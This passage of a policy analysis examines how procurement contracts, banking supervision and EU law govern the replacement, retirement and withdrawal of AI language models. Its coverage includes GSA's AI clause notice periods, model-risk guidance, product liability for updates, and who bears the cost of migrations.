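GSA's second draft, published on 17 June, covered only large language models that process government data. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, found that it greatly expanded the duties on model changes. Contractors would have had to give 30 days' written notice before replacing or materially changing any model, report emergency changes immediately, and describe any rollback available. Each notice would have had to cover the change's drawbacks and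 how the contractor had evaluated it. Letson and colleagues warned that contractors would need to monitor models closely enough to detect a subtle shift in performance and report it within a week.

GSA also asked for comments on whether a foreign owner could covertly alter a model and so affect government decisions while the contractor stayed the same, according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. For a government, a silent update can therefore be a security risk as well as a nuisance.

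GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. Palantir, which sells data software to the military and other agencies, wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, asked for a phased timetable and objected to duties that developers of open-weight models could not carry out. Much of the public dispute concerned other parts of the clause, especially its demand for "unbiased AI principles". When GSA cut most of that language, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman responded, "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026).

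GSA released the final version of its AI acquisition policy in late September. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains that contracting officers could use it at once because GSA issued it as a deviation from its own regulations. It became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. Formal rulemaking, with another round of comments, is still to come.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
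|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | AI systems of all kinds | Language models that process government data, except those embedded in common commercial products | Products where a language model is a material feature, including document and productivity tools |
| Old and new models side by side | Reasonable effort: 30 days for major versions, 15 for minor | A minimum evaluation period, with 30 days' notice before replacement | Reasonable efforts: 30 days for major versions, 15 for minor |
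| Report of weakened safeguards | Within 7 days of identifying the change | The same | The same |
| Agency's right to suspend use | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |

The final clause's wider coverage of office software matters for version changes because employees who write letters with an AI feature in a word processor have little chance to see which model it uses.

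### How much the overlap protects

Whether the notice period is 30 or 15 days depends on what counts as a minor version, which the March draft left undefined. Version numbers are a bad guide, because the step from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol looks minor, but Xu and Wu found that Sol did reliably worse on 15% of the mathematics problems they tested. An agency with a prepared test set could find such a drop in 15 days, but one that first had to collect and mark its cases probably could not.

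The protection is also weakest when a contractor resells or builds on another company's model, as many do, and this is likely where agencies need it most. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that the final clause makes an exception for these contractors. If the outside provider retires the model, the contractor only has to notify the agency within five business days and use its best efforts to give access to the successor as soon as one is available.

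Anthropic gave notice on Wednesday 30 September that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, so a contractor under the clause would have had until 7 October to tell the agency. That would have left 54 days before the model stopped, enough for a 30-day comparison. Google announced the retirement of Gemini 3.5 Flash on 8 October and began sending requests for it to another model the same day. A contractor could have reported the change only after it happened, and could not have offered an overlap.

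The seven-day report has a similar gap because the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change. In spring 2026, Anthropic took more than a week to find a bug in Claude Code that was deleting Claude's earlier reasoning. A contractor reselling such a product might learn of the bug from Anthropic's announcement, after the repair. The report would still help the agency, which could go back and check the work done while the bug was present.

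A vendor could satisfy both the GSA clause and the military's 30-day target by supplying a new model 30 days after its release and keeping the old one running for another 30 days. Neither document requires anyone to test the new model in that time.

Zava advises private companies to borrow the clause's structure for their own contracts. The insurer could ask when the evaluation period starts, and which address its developers can use to reach the new model while the old one still runs. It should also check the retirement dates of its testing tools. OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard and API to close on 30 November, the day Sonnet 4.5 stopped, so a team that used those tools to compare Claude models would have had to rebuild its tests during its migration. But an insurer has much less bargaining power than the federal government, and a provider selling to thousands of customers on standard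 terms may not negotiate.

### What bank supervisors expect

Banks have used other companies' models for decades, mostly to score credit or detect fraud. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on how banks should manage these models. Under the guidance, a bank that buys a model should ask the vendor for its test results, check the model on the bank's own customers, and keep comparing its predictions with what happens. It should also validate material changes and have a contingency plan in case the vendor stops supporting the model.

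In April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2, which excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. SR 26-2 therefore sets no standard for a bank that swaps the language model in its customer chatbot. The bank must still follow the general rules on outside suppliers, and it could sensibly choose to apply the advice in SR 11-7 as well.

In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied similar principles since May 2024. Its supervisory statement SS1/23 covers banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. These banks should validate a vendor's model to the same standard as one they built, and monitor it using their own results.

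These documents let a bank change models as often as it likes, provided it checks each change, and they let it keep an old version that still performs well. The bank pays for the validation. It also bears the risk that the vendor will disclose too little for a proper check, a common problem with hosted language models.

EU law goes further on withdrawal. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and insurers since January 2025, requires contracts for technology that supports critical functions to include a transition period. During that period, the supplier keeps providing the service while the customer moves elsewhere. An EU insurer that treats claims handling as critical could rely on this if its provider ended the contract. But if the provider only retired one model and offered another, it could argue that the service had never stopped, so the insurer would have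 to negotiate a clause that names the snapshot.

### Liability for a missing update, and for a bad one

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation from its maker without proving carelessness. It counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. Member states must pass national laws implementing the directive by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

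Under the older rules, a maker could usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. The new directive removes that defence if the maker still controls the product and the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A maker can therefore face claims whether it changes the model or leaves it alone. For example, the maker of the triage tool discussed under the approval rules could face claims if it learns that its model ranks some heart attacks as minor and does not fix it.

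- If a corrected version is available and the maker doesn't supply it, an injured patient can argue that the missing update made the tool defective.
- If the maker moves to a new model that handles heart attacks well but ranks sepsis too low, a patient with sepsis can argue that the update introduced the defect.
- If the maker supplies a good update and the hospital refuses to install it, the maker has a strong defence, because installation was outside its control.

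The third case fits software that the hospital runs on its own machines. The maker of a hosted tool usually installs updates itself, so it would rarely have that defence.

The directive lets makers decide whether to publish updates, but it can make them liable for resulting harm. The Cyber Resilience Act will require updates for security flaws. A maker that tested both versions, kept the results and can explain why it kept the old version or switched will be in a stronger position in court, since judges can order it to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses.

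Claims against a maker normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, but a substantial modification restarts the period. If courts treat each new base model as a substantial modification, a maker that replaces its model every year could face claims about the tool for much longer than one that sold a frozen version.

The model's provider may also be liable. The directive covers the makers of components, and a language model inside a triage tool plausibly counts as a component. A patient could then claim the full amount from either company, and neither could exclude that liability through its terms of service. The companies would have to divide the liability between themselves, which will be hard when the tool's maker chose the snapshot and the provider controlled the filters.

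The home insurer faces less risk under the directive, which compensates people for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. If the assistant rejects a valid claim, the customer loses money, which the directive doesn't cover, and would have to sue under the policy or another law.

### Powers to stop a model

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can also request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and open talks with the provider.

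The Commission has had these powers only since 2 August 2026. In the better-known cases, governments used other laws to stop a model. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. The service returned after OpenAI added privacy information and age checks. The authority issued a similar order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. In June 2026 the US government's export controls led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 for everyone.

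The Italian orders concerned personal data and the American one concerned the nationality of users, so they are weak evidence of how a regulator would handle a model that had become less accurate or easier to jailbreak. But they show that such orders can cut off customers who have no part in the dispute.

Governments can have a similar effect as buyers. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the US government ordered all federal agencies in early 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology. The dispute reportedly began when the military demanded the right to use the company's model for "all lawful purposes". By late October, GSA was offering agencies a 40% discount on Claude, according to Wilkinson's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). An agency that had just moved its tools to another company's model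 could then consider moving them back, but it would have to test them a second time.

### Who has to act, and who pays

None of these rules requires a private deployer such as the insurer to adopt a provider's newest model. The strongest requirement to upgrade comes from the Department of War, and it applies to the department's own purchases.

| Rule | Effect on model changes | Who bears the cost |
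|---|---|---|
| Department of War memo | Requires the AI office to arrange for new models within 30 days | Vendors deliver them; military users live with any regressions |
| GSA clause | Permits changes but requires notice, and an overlap where the contractor can reasonably provide one | Contractors run two versions and write the notices; agencies do any comparison |
| SR 11-7 (until April 2026) and SS1/23 | Permit changes that the bank has validated | The bank |
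| Digital Operational Resilience Act | Permits changes but requires a transition period when a critical service ends | The supplier, which may charge more for it |
| Product Liability Directive | Permits both upgrading and staying, with liability for defects either way | The product's maker, and possibly the model's provider |
| AI Act, Article 93 | Lets the Commission forbid a model's further sale | The provider loses revenue; deployers pay for their own migration |

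Where a rule puts the cost on a contractor or maker, customers are likely to pay part of it through higher prices. Fixed costs also fall hardest on small suppliers, because a firm with one government customer has to do nearly as much work to track model changes as a large contractor with hundreds of contracts. GSA eased the burden in the final clause by covering only subcontractors that handle government data, and by capping a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after a termination for cause at 25% of the order's value. Even so, a small contractor still has to notice when its provider changes the model.
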